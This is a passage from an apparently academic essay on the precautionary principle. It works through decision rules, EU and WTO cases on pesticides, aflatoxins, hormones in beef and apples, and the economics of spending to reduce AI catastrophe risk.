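Without such a limit, the efficiency requirement tends to favour the cheapest measure, however little it does. A notice on the city's website would cost almost nothing and would meet the consistency requirement, since it could hardly hurt anyone, but it might leave 100 people ill. Steel's short statement of the efficiency requirement does not mention how well a precaution works, so a city that read it literally would publish the notice and do nothing more. Setting a safety target first, as in the procedure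 that Rechnitzer describes, avoids this problem because only measures that meet the target are then compared on cost.

The target then largely determines how much the city spends. With a limit of 50 illnesses, the city would issue the warning for €2 million. With a limit of 10, it would install filters for €4 million. If it accepted no illnesses, it would have to pipe in safe water from the mountains for, say, €30 million. Each choice is efficient for its target. This supports Munthe's complaint that proportional precautions can differ greatly in what they cost people. The same is true of any cost-effectiveness rule, because the rule doesn't set its own aim, which here is the chosen level of protection.

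Officials who set a target still need to know roughly how bad the worst case is, even though they don't need its probability. The city relies on the claim that filters leave at most 5 people ill. If the true maximum is 12, B breaks the limit too.

### Worst cases and regrets

The city can compare its options in other ways if it puts a price on illness. Suppose it counts each case as a loss of €1 million and considers only two possibilities, that the solvent is harmless or that it does the most damage it can. The mountain pipeline is now measure D.

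| Measure | Total loss if harmless (€ million) | Total loss if very toxic (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| A: new wells | 10 | 15 |
| B: filters | 4 | 9 |
| C: warning | 2 | 42 |
| D: mountain water | 30 | 30 |

The maximin rule selects B, the option with the least bad worst case. Minimax regret compares each option with the best the city could have done and selects the one with the smallest maximum shortfall. B falls €2 million short of C if the solvent is harmless and is the best choice if the solvent is toxic, so this rule also selects B.

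Suppose that A and B are unavailable. Maximin selects D, because a certain loss of €30 million is better than a possible loss of €42 million. Minimax regret selects C, because C's loss can exceed D's by at most €12 million, while D's can exceed C's by €28 million. Steel notes that different authors have based the precautionary principle on each of these rules, and that the principle cannot be identical to both. The efficiency requirement does not settle which rule to use, so the city has to decide how much it minds paying for a pipeline that it may not need.

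### Ranges of probabilities

People who lack reliable probabilities may still know something about what is likely. Stefánsson gives the example of solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. A decision-maker may have good reason to think that it would reduce the chance of a climate catastrophe, and that this reduction outweighs the added chance of some unforeseen harm, without being able to put a number on either.

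Experts may also agree on a range for *p*, the chance that the solvent is very toxic. The expected loss is 4 + 5*p* with the filters and 2 + 40*p* with the warning, so the filters are better whenever *p* is above 2/35, or about 6 per cent. If the experts' estimates run from 10 to 50 per cent, the city can choose the filters without settling which expert is right. If they run from 1 to 20 per cent, the filters are better on some estimates and the warning is better on others.

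The philosopher Rush Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, discusses a two-stage rule for cases like this. The authority first keeps every option that has the best expected result on at least one permissible estimate, which leaves B and C. It then compares the expected results of these two options, each on the estimate least favourable to it. At 20 per cent, the expected loss is €5 million with the filters and €10 million with the warning, so the authority chooses the filters. The rule applies precaution only at the second stage, to narrow down the options that ordinary weighing of gains and losses has left open.

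The lexical-utility model of Bartha and his co-authors reverses Stewart's order by putting the chance of catastrophe first. If the city regarded even five illnesses as a catastrophe, it would choose the mountain pipeline under this model, because no other measure eliminates the chance of that outcome. Stewart's rule excludes the pipeline unless the city puts a much higher price on illness. Stewart expects his order to appeal to people who start from expected utility, and Bartha's to appeal to committed supporters of precaution. Steel's account is closer to Bartha's, since it considers cost only after a precaution has qualified on other grounds.

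### A wall that can be raised later

An authority can also look for a robust adaptive plan, which does tolerably well in many possible futures and includes steps for adjusting it as events unfold. Steel lists robust adaptive planning among the ideas that others have connected with precaution.

A port that needs a sea wall might have three options. A low wall costs €3 million but would allow €60 million of damage if the sea rose a lot. A high wall costs €12 million and prevents the damage. A low wall on wide foundations costs €5 million, and the port can raise it later for another €9 million. If the sea hardly rises, the three options cost €3 million, €12 million and €5 million. If it rises a lot, they cost €63 million, €12 million and €14 million, including damage. In both cases, the extendable wall costs €2 million more than the cheapest option.

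The port still has to decide how far above the cheapest option is tolerable, and it can test its plan only against futures that somebody has thought of. It also needs enough warning to act. Engineers usually have years to raise a wall as the sea rises, but a toxic solvent may show no effects until people fall ill twenty years after drinking it, when new filters will not help them.

### Quick tests and slow tests

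In chemicals regulation, one of Steel's own cases, choosing a precaution includes choosing how to gather evidence. Toxicologists can test substances quickly and make more mistakes, or slowly and make fewer. Slow testing is better if only accuracy matters, but it leaves untested chemicals on sale for longer.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 chemicals need testing and that 100 of them are harmful. A laboratory can run 10 slow tests a year, which give the right answer 95 per cent of the time, or 200 quick ones, which are right 80 per cent of the time. The regulator restricts whatever fails. After five years the results would be roughly these:

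| | Slow test | Quick test |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals tested | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmful chemicals restricted | 5 | 80 |
| Harmful chemicals still on sale | 95 | 20 |
| Harmless chemicals restricted by mistake | 2 | 180 |

If the two programmes cost the same to run, the quick test is better when leaving a harmful chemical on sale is more than about two and a half times as bad as restricting a harmless one. This threshold depends on the proportion of chemicals that are harmful. If only 10 in 1,000 were harmful, it would rise to about 26 times. The regulator does not know the proportion, because nobody has tested the chemicals yet.

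Steel's rule against continual delay excludes one argument for the slow test, that regulators should wait for the best evidence before doing anything. At 10 tests a year, they would wait a century for the last result. The rule does not show that quick tests are always better, and combining the two tests may cost the least. Regulators could place mild restrictions, such as warning labels, on the 260 chemicals that fail the quick test, then give them the slow test, starting with the ones that the most people are exposed to. Mistakes would cost less because the first restriction is mild.

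The choice of test also involves a value judgement. According to the argument from inductive risk, anyone who decides how much evidence is enough must consider which kind of error would be worse. Critics reply that this confuses accepting a hypothesis with acting as if it were true. Even if that distinction matters in pure science, it matters little here because the regulator acts on the test result.

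### Costs that are hard to compare

The burdens of many precautions aren't only financial. Suppose a government can slow an epidemic by closing schools, by closing care homes to visitors, or by doing half of each. One defensible view ranks closing schools as the least costly, doing half of each second, and closing care homes to visitors last. Another defensible view reverses that order, so the rule "prefer the less costly" gives no single answer.

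Stewart describes one approach that would still let a government rule something out. The government may choose any option that comes first on at least one defensible ranking. It could close the schools or the care homes, but it could not choose the compromise, which comes second on both rankings. It reaches the same result whether it considers all the options together or lets two committees draw up shortlists first, so nobody can manipulate the decision by rearranging the agenda.

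The compromise is excluded on the assumption that only two rankings are defensible. Excluding it seems odd, since many governments would probably pick it. If it is also defensible to give lost schooling and loneliness similar weight, the compromise may come first on that ranking. The approach remains useful because it excludes any measure that no defensible ranking puts first, even when the costs have no common unit.

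Adding up costs in one unit can also hide who bears them. *Efficient or Fair?*, a study of flood protection on the lower Rhine, compared several principles for choosing defences. Minimising total cost served some areas well but increased flood risk in others. Forbidding any increase in risk prevented this, but the benefits still went disproportionately to certain areas. Dividing the risk reduction equally cost more, left a larger total risk and served the high-risk areas very poorly. An authority applying Steel's requirement could include the ban on added risk in its target and look for the cheapest plan that meets it.

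Cost estimates are uncertain too, and they often come from the companies that would have to pay. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* reports strong opposition to the precautionary principle from vested interests that perceive short-term economic costs. Supporters of a measure have the opposite incentive, to understate its cost. A useful check is to ask how wrong an estimate must be to change the decision. The filters would have to cost two and a half times their estimated price before new wells became as cheap, so a moderate error would not change the decision. If a rival filter was estimated to be only 5 per cent cheaper, the estimates could not reliably show which filter cost less, and the city should choose either one.

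### Paying less for a higher risk of catastrophe

An authority may want to accept a somewhat higher chance of catastrophe because a measure is much cheaper. In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson published two proofs that a precautionary decision rule conflicts with other reasonable principles of choice. Defenders of the rule replied that he assumed too much about what people can compare. Stewart strengthens both proofs so that they also cover cases where people cannot rank all the probabilities or values.

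One proof concerns a rule that compares measures by their total chance of catastrophe and treats equal chances as a tie. Suppose two measures leave the same total chance, but the likelier disaster would destroy a city under one and a continent under the other. The rule treats them as tied, but it is surely better, all else equal, to make the worse disaster less likely. Stewart acknowledges that a supporter of precaution might give up the part of the rule about ties, which seems the right response. The authority could then break ties by severity first and cost second.

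The other proof bears directly on efficiency. It uses a more cautious rule for two options that could lead to equally bad catastrophes, where neither chance is negligible. The rule excludes an option that is sufficiently more likely than the other to end in catastrophe. The conflicting principle requires only that the riskier option be acceptable in at least one such pair, perhaps because it costs far less. Steel had objected to Peterson's original version that nobody could say, except arbitrarily, what increase in the chance of catastrophe would exactly offset a given benefit. Stewart replies that the contradiction does not require an exact offset.

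According to Stefánsson, Steel accepts that the cautious rule follows from his own account. Under that rule, a lower price can never make up for a sufficiently greater chance of catastrophe, so efficiency can rank only precautions whose catastrophic risks are close together. That position is defensible, but it can lead to inconsistent preferences. Suppose ten measures form a series in which each is €1 million cheaper than the one before and half a percentage point more likely to end in catastrophe. An authority that ignores differences of less than one point will prefer each measure to the one before it, but it will also prefer the first to the tenth, because 4.5 points is too much to ignore. Stefánsson proves that, under modest further assumptions, any rule that ignores small differences and allows even weak trade-offs produces this kind of inconsistency.

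The authority can avoid cycling between measures by comparing each one with the safest on the list. It would then choose the second measure, the cheapest whose risk is less than one point higher than the safest measure's. However, that choice might change if someone added a still safer measure, even one too expensive for anyone to want.

### One budget for several threats

Governments face many threats at once and must pay for all their precautions from one budget. Steel and Bartha respond to the objection that the precautionary principle cannot guide how to divide resources among several possible catastrophes, or between catastrophes and lesser risks. They use the lexical-utility model to prove which division is best under different assumptions.

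An invented example shows why splitting money between threats can be best. A country has a 50 per cent chance of avoiding a deadly epidemic and a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a nuclear accident. If the two are independent, its chance of avoiding both is 45 per cent. For each threat, the first €5 billion spent on prevention adds 8 percentage points to the chance of avoiding it, and the next €5 billion adds 2. Spending €10 billion on the epidemic alone raises the chance of avoiding both to 54 per cent, spending it all on the accident raises it to 50 per cent, and dividing it equally raises it to about 57 per cent.

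This calculation uses probabilities that an authority may lack. With rougher knowledge, the country can still take the cheap, well-supported steps against each threat before paying for the last expensive improvement against the most frightening one, although it can't determine exactly where to stop.

A further difficulty is that if reducing the chance of catastrophe always comes first, schools get no money as long as another euro could make disaster even slightly less likely. Steel and Bartha say their model can still recommend a balance between disaster prevention and other concerns. It could do so, for example, if neglecting ordinary services made disasters more likely, as closing hospitals might during an epidemic. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne generalise the model so that ordinary expected utility theory becomes a special case, which accommodates an authority that does not want to give catastrophes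 absolute priority.

Dividing the work among agencies creates another problem if each may ignore risks below some threshold. Suppose 100 agencies each choose the cheapest measure that keeps the yearly chance of a catastrophe in their own field below 1 in 1,000. The chance of at least one catastrophe could still be almost 10 per cent a year. Stefánsson argues that under a threshold rule a planner would have to assess all policies together, which is not feasible. A government could instead set an overall limit and give each agency a share of it. It would then have to decide which agencies get larger shares, possibly without a reliable figure for any of the risks.

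## Whether examining costs and benefits undercuts precaution

An authority may know which precaution is cheapest and still doubt that any precaution is worth its cost. The European Commission's duty to examine benefits and costs addresses that doubt. One argument against any such duty is that it defeats the purpose of precaution:

1. Authorities take precautionary measures when science cannot supply reliable probabilities.
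2. Cost-benefit analysis weights each possible gain or loss by its probability, so it gives no result without probabilities.
3. An authority that must complete such an analysis before acting can therefore only wait for the probabilities or make them up.
4. If it waits, the threat continues for as long as the science is unsettled, which the precautionary principle was meant to prevent.
5. If it makes up the probabilities and follows the result, it is doing ordinary cost-benefit analysis with bad data, and the precautionary principle adds nothing.

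The duty would then either block precaution or empty it of content.

Majone (2002), a critic of the precautionary principle, argues in *What Price Safety?* that knowledge comes in degrees and that there is no separate class of cases without probabilities. Toxicologists always have to extrapolate, for example from large doses in animals to small doses in people, and several curves will fit the same data. He adds that someone who is completely ignorant about which of several events will happen must regard them as equally likely, and so has probabilities for them.

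This last step is doubtful because the result depends on how one lists the events. The chance of harm is one half if the list is "harmless" and "harmful", but two thirds if it is "harmless", "bad for the liver" and "bad for the kidneys", even though nobody has learned anything more about the chemical. Majone's point about degrees is better, since a rough range of probabilities can settle a decision, as it did for the city choosing water filters.

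Majone also argues that the only consistent rule is to minimise the expected loss. In his example, the first option causes ten extra deaths if a substance is toxic and none if it is not, while the second causes one death either way. The minimax rule, which he considers similar to the precautionary principle, always selects the second option. The expected-loss rule selects it only if the chance of toxicity is above 10 per cent. If the first option would cause 1.1 deaths instead of ten, minimax still selects the second, but the expected-loss rule does so only if the chance of toxicity is above about 91 per cent. This is a good objection to minimax, but neither the European Commission nor Steel requires officials to follow that rule.

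Majone makes one exception, for losses without an upper limit, and cites the Rio Declaration's "serious and irreversible damage" as an example. But damage can be irreversible and still limited, like the loss of a single species of fish. So either the exception covers far fewer cases than the Rio Declaration's wording does, or it rests on something other than losses without an upper limit.

### What the Commission asks officials to compare

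Section 6.3.4 of the Communication is less demanding than the argument assumes. Officials must compare the consequences of action and inaction in terms of "the overall cost to the Community" (now the EU). They should include an economic cost-benefit analysis only where it is appropriate and feasible, and they may also consider how well an option would work and whether the public would accept it. Officials who have no probabilities can do all this by describing what might happen under each option and who would bear the cost, so the duty doesn't force them to wait until the risk is quantified.

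The requirement to examine costs and benefits may instead be too easy to satisfy. Majone complains that public acceptability is an "adjustable peg" that can justify any measure, and that nobody knows who is supposed to determine it. This is fair, but the European Commission also requires a measure to produce "an overall advantage as regards reducing risks to an acceptable level". That would at least rule out banning a product if everyone would switch to something more dangerous.

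The weight given to health is also unclear. In section 6.3.4 the Commission gives public health "greater weight" than economic considerations, without saying how much greater, but in the document's summary health "takes precedence" over them. Suppose a ban would save one life and cost €1 billion. If officials normally value a life saved at €5 million and give health double weight, the benefit is €10 million and the ban fails. If health takes strict precedence, the ban passes whatever it costs. Strict precedence would make costs irrelevant whenever a measure improved health at all, so "greater weight" fits better with a duty to examine them.

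A more serious problem is that officials are to compare the "most likely" consequences. Suppose a new refrigerant is probably harmless, but chemists see a 5 per cent chance that it will cause 20,000 deaths. A ban would cost €500 million. The most likely consequence of inaction is that nobody dies, so the ban appears to cost €500 million and achieve nothing. The same would be true if the possible toll were 20 million. Yet the expected toll of inaction is 1,000 deaths, and the small chance of disaster was the reason for considering a ban.

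Majone criticises the same phrase, although he thinks the Commission is too cautious. He says a consistent decision has to consider all the consequences, and that people who know nothing about the probabilities cannot say which consequences are most likely. The second point matters less in practice, since people can often rank outcomes by likelihood without putting numbers on them.

The phrase probably should not be read so strictly. It occurs once in section 6.3.4 but not in the boxed conclusion to that section or in the document's summary. The European Commission also wants scientists to report how severe, persistent and reversible a hazard may be, and wants officials to take account of credible minority opinions. Collecting this information would serve little purpose if officials then had to ignore every harm that was less likely than not. "Plausible" would have been a better word, because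 an official who prefers to do nothing can quote the current wording.

### Two judgments about bees

In 2012, after losses of bee colonies, the Commission decided to review its approval of four insecticides: fipronil and the neonicotinoids clothianidin, thiamethoxam and imidacloprid. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assessed the risks to bees, and in 2013 the Commission restricted all four. The manufacturers sued, and the General Court (formerly the Court of First Instance) decided both sets of claims on 17 May 2018.

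BASF, which makes fipronil, largely won its case against the Commission. According to the General Court of the European Union's *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018), the Commission had limited fipronil to greenhouses and the seeds of a few vegetables, such as leeks and onions, without first comparing the consequences of acting and of not acting. The court held that this omission breached the precautionary principle and annulled the limits. In *Pfizer*, the same court had called cost-benefit analysis an expression of proportionality. Since the fipronil judgment, EU law also treats examining costs and benefits as part of precaution itself, which makes it harder to argue that the two are opposed.

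The practical effect was small. The General Court of the European Union explains that a separate ban on selling fipronil-treated seeds remained in force because BASF did not sell such seeds and so had no right to challenge it. Agri-Pulse's *European court backs neonicotinoid restrictions* reports that growers would notice no difference because BASF had decided not to renew fipronil's registration as a seed treatment.

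Bayer and Syngenta, which make the neonicotinoids, made a similar complaint and lost. The Commission had not produced a formal impact assessment for their products either, but it did have an internal note of 21 January 2013, written to get the responsible Commissioner's approval for the proposed restrictions. An annex to the note gave the main results of a study, commissioned by the companies, on how a ban would affect the economy, jobs and the EU's environmental record. The annex also mentioned that the Commission had no complete overview of the alternative products, and that environmental groups and a study for the European Parliament called for a total ban.

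The judges thought this was enough. They reasoned that section 6.3.4 prescribes no particular format, so officials do not have to write a formal report or calculate exact costs, as long as they acquaint themselves with the possible effects of action and inaction and take them into account. The judges added that exact calculations will usually be impossible because they depend on facts that nobody knows, and that an authority that knew all the consequences would not need the precautionary principle. They thus agreed that precaution is for cases where important numbers are missing, but concluded that officials must still do at least a rough analysis.

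A regulator can therefore comply with very little work, and its opponents may do some of it. The companies' study was meant to show that the restrictions would be too expensive, but the Commission used its own summary of that study to prove that it had considered the expense.

The judges also accepted thin evidence about the side effects. The companies warned that farmers would return to older insecticides, often sprayed on leaves and used in higher doses, and that nobody had assessed these products for bees by the same standards. The judges agreed that the Commission had to expect some of this. However, the companies' study had not examined how the replacements would affect bees, and member states could still allow emergency use of the restricted products for up to 120 days. Germany, France, Italy and Slovenia had already suspended some uses for several years without reporting harm to productivity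 or the environment, and the judges allowed the Commission to infer that there had been no significant harm.

Syngenta objected that the Commission had not looked for any harm, which is a good objection as far as bees are concerned. Farmers complain to their governments about lost harvests, so silence about productivity is some evidence that harvests did not suffer much. Bees poisoned by a replacement spray are much easier to overlook without a field study. Under Steel's consistency requirement, evidence about the replacements would matter as much as evidence about neonicotinoids, and a few weeks of research in early 2013 could at least have established what was known.

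Bayer appealed the judgment to the Court of Justice. According to Agence Europe's *Commission’s decision to restrict use of three bee-killing neonicotinoid pesticides was justified*, the Court confirmed on 6 May 2021 that the precautionary principle justified the restrictions.

### Peanuts, liver cancer and African exports

Aflatoxins are carcinogens produced by moulds that grow on peanuts, cereals and other crops. In the late 1990s the European Commission proposed strict limits on them in food. Majone uses the proposal to show what precaution can cost. He cites a study by World Bank economists, who used trade data from 1989 to 1998 for EU members and nine African countries. They estimated that Africa's exports of cereals, dried fruits and nuts to the EU would be 64 per cent lower under the new limits than under the international standard, a loss of about $700 million a year.

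The health benefit was tiny in comparison. The proposed limit for aflatoxin B1 was 2 parts per billion, compared with 9 under the international guideline. Majone reports that the stricter limit would prevent 1.4 liver cancer deaths per billion people, which he puts at less than one death a year in the EU. About 33,000 people in the EU died of the disease each year.

These figures are consistent. The EU had about 375 million inhabitants at the time, so 1.4 deaths per billion comes to roughly one death every two years. Dividing the lost exports by the deaths avoided gives about $1.3 billion per life saved.

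That number overstates the cost in some ways. Farmers who sell less also spend less on growing and shipping, so their income falls by less than their sales, although Majone thinks few of them could find other buyers. The $700 million is also the difference in export value between two possible rules, not a fall from what Africa was actually earning. If it represents 64 per cent of exports, they would have been worth about $1.1 billion under the international standard and $0.4 billion under the EU's.

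The estimate of deaths is also uncertain, since it relies on extrapolating from high to low doses, a method Majone himself describes as shaky. But even a hundredfold error would not change the verdict. If each life saved is worth $10 million, the limit brings a benefit of about $5 million a year, and if it saved a hundred times as many lives, the benefit would still be below $700 million. Officials could have reached that conclusion without a reliable probability of cancer, so a cost-benefit analysis does not always require reliable probabilities.

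The trade figure has turned out to be the weaker one. In *Does European aflatoxin regulation hurt groundnut exporters from Africa?* (2012), Bo Xiong and John Beghin studied trade after the EU harmonised and tightened its limits in 2002. They found no significant effect on African exports of groundnuts (peanuts) and thought that domestic supply problems held exporters back more than the limits did. They measured what happened after the rules changed, whereas the World Bank economists were making a forecast. The forecast loss of $700 million also covered cereals and dried fruits, so the study does not refute all of it. But if the true loss was close to zero, Majone's strongest example is much less persuasive.

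In this case the estimated cost of the precaution was the least reliable number, although critics of cost-benefit analysis usually stress uncertainty about the danger. An official who trusted the cost estimate because economists had expressed it in dollars would have made a serious mistake.

The European Commission would not have required officials to count the African losses, because its comparison covers only the overall cost to the Community. The limits might then have passed easily, since officials would have weighed half a death a year against slightly higher peanut prices. Majone calls this omission "at best, undiplomatic", given the EU's promises to help poor countries. It also weakens the examination where people most need it. Foreign producers cannot vote against a European rule, so European officials have little reason to consider those producers' losses unless required to.

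### Paralysis, missing prices and double counting

Sunstein, who made the best-known charge of incoherence against the precautionary principle, defends cost-benefit analysis as a correction for how people think about danger. People fear vivid risks, pay too little attention to how likely they are and overlook the harm a remedy can do. A full list of costs and benefits shows the decision-maker both the harm from the danger and the harm from the remedy. He does not treat the monetary total as final, and he accepts a limited role for precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. His defence fits the cases above well, since a regulator thinking only of bees or of liver cancer could easily forget the replacement sprays or the African farmers.

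One of Steel's two objections to making precaution depend on an analysis of costs and benefits is that it causes paralysis, the continual delay that his meta-precautionary principle forbids. This objection is strong against a duty to prove that a measure's benefits exceed its costs, but much weaker against a duty to examine what is known and then decide. The fipronil judgment shows that a court can annul a measure for breaching even the duty to examine, but the Commission could have avoided that result with a few pages of honest comparison.

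Steel's other objection is that some values share no common scale. An analyst can put a market price on a lost harvest but has no obvious way to express the survival of a species in euros. The total is misleading if the analyst leaves the species out, and it depends on an invented price if the analyst includes it.

The philosopher Charlotte Werndl has replied that this objection is overstated, and there are good reasons to agree. Governments already decide how much to spend on saving lives or landscapes, so they make these trade-offs even when they don't write down a price. Analysts can also list effects without pricing them, as section 6.3.4 allows. And many decisions would be the same at any reasonable price.

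The objection still applies when the outcome depends on the price put on what is being protected. Suppose a ban would cost €20 million and save a marsh that different methods value at anything from €5 million to €80 million. Officials must then decide whether the marsh is worth €20 million. The analysis has given them a clearer question than whether they care about nature, but Steel is right that it can't settle that question for them.

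Manson's charge that Steel counts the same harms more than once also applies to the Commission's approach. Suppose toxicologists make cautious assumptions that raise their estimate of deaths tenfold, and officials then give health double weight. The measure's health benefits then count for twenty times as much as they would under the best estimate alone, and the officials may not know about the tenfold increase. The European Commission concedes in an annex to its guidelines that combining worst-case assumptions exaggerates the real risk. Scientists can avoid the problem by giving officials a best estimate with a range, so that officials add any extra weight for safety once and openly.

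### How much to spend against an AI catastrophe

Economists have begun to apply cost-benefit methods to the possibility that AI will cause a global catastrophe, for which probability estimates are extremely poor. Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from how much people give up to avoid other risks of death. He estimates that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. He concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI can be justified, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

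A simplified calculation shows how much such results depend on the assumed probability. American regulators value a life saved at very roughly $10 million, or about 100 times the average annual income. At that value, removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth a year's income to each person. The table spreads that sum over ten years and ignores interest. The last column assumes the spending removes only a tenth of the risk.

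| Assumed chance of catastrophe within ten years | Worth paying each year to remove it all | Worth paying each year to remove a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% of income | 10% of income |
| 1% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

The amount is proportional to the probability. For an economy of $30 trillion a year, the last column ranges from $3 trillion to $3 billion. Two analysts who agree about everything except the chance of catastrophe could therefore recommend budgets that differ by a factor of 1,000. The effectiveness of the spending matters just as much, and nobody has good data on that either.

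The method also fails in the top row, since nobody can give up their whole income for ten years. Economists derive the value of a life from how people respond to small risks, such as the extra pay they want for dangerous jobs, and that value is not a reliable guide to large risks. The end of humanity may also be worse than eight billion separate deaths, because it would prevent all future lives. If so, every figure in the table should be higher.

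The original argument would be strong if a law required officials to complete this calculation before acting on AI, because a company could block any measure by insisting that the probability of catastrophe was 0.01 per cent, and a worried official could justify almost anything by assuming 10 per cent. Officials can instead calculate the probability at which a measure breaks even, as with the city's filters. Sunstein also recommends this approach when an agency lacks numbers. A programme that costs 0.1 per cent of income a year and removes a tenth of the risk breaks even at a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe.

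The same method works for delay. Suppose postponing a powerful AI system for a year costs everyone 2 per cent of that year's income. On the values used in the table, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.02 percentage points. If the system would also have led to medical advances that prevented one death per thousand people that year, roughly an eighth of all deaths, the reduction would have to be more than 0.12 percentage points. Whether a year's delay would achieve that depends mostly on what researchers and governments did with the time.

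## Provisional measures and their review

A precautionary measure gives scientists time to find out whether a threat is real. Review, the last of the European Commission's five conditions, governs how long the measure may stay in force and what should happen in the meantime.

Under section 6.3.5 of the European Commission's Communication, an authority may keep a provisional measure for as long as the scientific data are incomplete, imprecise or inconclusive and society still considers the risk too high to accept. The measure may have a deadline, but when it ends usually depends on what scientists learn.

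A review of a provisional measure covers the chosen level of protection as well as the science. For example, a town might close a beach because a new alga may be toxic. The town reopens the beach if tests show that the alga is harmless, but if they show that it is poisonous, the beach stays closed as an ordinary safety measure based on evidence. The town may also reopen the beach while the tests are still inconclusive if residents decide the risk is acceptable.

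### Who supplies the missing evidence

The closure could last forever if nobody tested the alga, so the Commission requires research to continue and wants officials to re-examine each measure in light of the results and the measure's own effects. In its account of the WTO rules, it adds that governments should not use budgets or political priorities to justify excessive delays. The Commission does not specify how much research is enough, so a ministry could fund one small study a year and claim to comply.

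An authority can also require the producer to supply the evidence, as the approval rules for medicines and pesticides do. For most other products, according to EUR-Lex, consumers and their associations have to show that the product is dangerous, and a precautionary measure can shift that burden to the producer only case by case.

According to the EUR-Lex summary, the producer may have to prove "the absence of danger", which no study can do. The Commission's own conclusion refers instead to the evidence needed for a comprehensive risk evaluation, which a competent laboratory can often produce.

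Producers will not always pay for the research needed to review a ban. Suppose a study costs €10 million and has a 30 per cent chance of clearing a banned additive that would then earn its producer €20 million. The expected gain is only €6 million, so the producer does not commission the study and the ban stays, whether or not the additive is dangerous. Producers have even less reason to pay if their competitors could also sell the additive once the ban ended. This is a good argument against a general rule that producers must supply the evidence, and for using public money when the results matter to consumers.

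### Insufficient evidence and uncertainty

Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement makes research and review binding on WTO members that take provisional measures. In *Japan – Apples* (2003), the WTO Appellate Body listed its four conditions:

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The state bases its measure on the pertinent information that is available.
3. The state seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment of the risk.
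4. The state reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

A state must meet conditions 1 and 2 to adopt a measure, and conditions 3 and 4 to keep it. No fixed number of years counts as reasonable, because some information is much harder to obtain.

Japan wanted to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple trees. It required at least three inspections a year of American orchards that exported to Japan, and it refused apples from any orchard if the disease appeared within 500 metres. But two centuries of research and experience suggested that the risk from ripe, healthy-looking apples was negligible, and the experts the WTO panel consulted were increasingly confident in that evidence.

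Japan pointed out that nobody knew how the disease had crossed oceans. It distinguished "new uncertainty", about a newly identified risk, from "unresolved uncertainty", which persists despite much research, and argued that Article 5.7 covered both. The Appellate Body replied that the article applies when evidence is insufficient for an adequate assessment of the risk, which is not the same as scientific uncertainty. Prevost (2005) calls this insufficiency the "trigger" for the article.

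An insurer, for example, cannot know whether a particular brick house will burn down, but it has enough evidence about brick houses to assess the risk. It may have no such evidence for a house made of a new plastic. The insurer is uncertain whether either house will burn down, but its evidence is insufficient only for the plastic one.

The ruling still leaves room for precaution, since the Appellate Body accepted that Article 5.7 also covers questions that scientists have studied at length without getting reliable results. Japan lost because the research on apples had produced reliable results.

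### Hormones in beef

The EU's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones is a harder case. Drovers' *WTO vindicates sanctions in the EU-hormone dispute* dates the dispute to 1996. The United States won the first round, and in 1999 the WTO allowed it to impose extra duties on European goods. A 2003 directive made the ban permanent for one hormone, oestradiol-17β, and provisional for five others, including testosterone and progesterone. In its *U.S. Oral Statement* (2008), the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) dismissed the directive as a re-packaging of the old ban on the same six hormones.

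American exporters faced the same ban as before, but the new label mattered legally because Article 5.7 does not require a full risk assessment. The EU now needed the evidence on the five hormones to be insufficient. The United States pointed out that scientists had studied them intensively for decades, that international standards for four of them had existed for over 20 years, and that the EU itself had claimed in the first case to have enough evidence for a risk assessment. The EU replied that the evidence had gaps on the effects on certain groups of people, the effects of different doses, cancers that take a long time to appear, and harm to growth and reproduction.

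In 2008 a WTO panel rejected the provisional ban. It held that where international standards exist, the evidence can become insufficient again only if a "critical mass" of new evidence challenges the fundamentals of existing knowledge. The WTO Appellate Body reversed this finding the same year because the test came too close to requiring a scientific revolution. New evidence from a qualified and respected source is enough if it casts doubt on whether the older evidence still permits an objective assessment.

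The Appellate Body also said that evidence is not insufficient merely because scientists could do more research, since they always can. A state should be able to name the gaps in the evidence and the steps it will take to fill them, although it need not guarantee results. The Appellate Body added that insufficiency is "not a perennial state". This is a reasonable demand on governments, but some questions stay open for decades despite continued research.

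The Appellate Body also reversed the finding against the permanent ban on oestradiol-17β, according to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties. This did not establish that either ban was lawful. *Hormone Ban in Dispute Again*, from the American Society of International Law, describes the result as a refusal to reject either the ban or the American and Canadian sanctions. The Appellate Body left the question to further proceedings, but in 2009 the EU and the United States made a deal instead. The EU let in more beef from untreated cattle, and the United States gave up its extra duties. The ban remains in force, and its provisional part is more than twenty years old.

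Vecchione argues in *Is It Possible to Provide Evidence of Insufficient Evidence* that the WTO has prevented any application of the precautionary principle, partly because a defending state must prove that the evidence is insufficient. This seems too strong after the hormone ruling, since a state can prove a gap in the evidence by pointing to a study that nobody has done. But she is right that the task is awkward when an international body has already completed a risk assessment. The Appellate Body treats such an assessment as relevant but not decisive.

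The aim of the hormone ban raises a more serious doubt. The Appellate Body accepted that a state that chooses a strict level of protection may need research that other states do not. For example, a state that accepts one extra cancer per thousand people might rely on high-dose tests, while a state that accepts only one per million would need to know what happens at very low doses. But the EU described its level to the panel as "no risk from exposure to unnecessary additional residues".

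No research can show that a residue carries no risk. If 3,000 people eat something and none of them falls ill, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident only that it harms fewer than about one person in 1,000. With 3 million people the limit falls to about one in a million, but it never reaches zero. Research therefore cannot justify lifting a ban that aims for zero risk unless the EU accepts some risk. The Commission had ruled out zero risk as an aim in 2000.

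### Expiry dates, review clauses and conditions

A measure can still be provisional after twenty years. If a chemical may cause cancer thirty years after exposure, scientists may need at least that long to settle the question. A reviewer can learn more from asking whether the authority can name the missing evidence, whether anyone is gathering it, and whether any result would persuade the authority to lift the measure, since a measure that no finding could lift is permanent even if it is called provisional.

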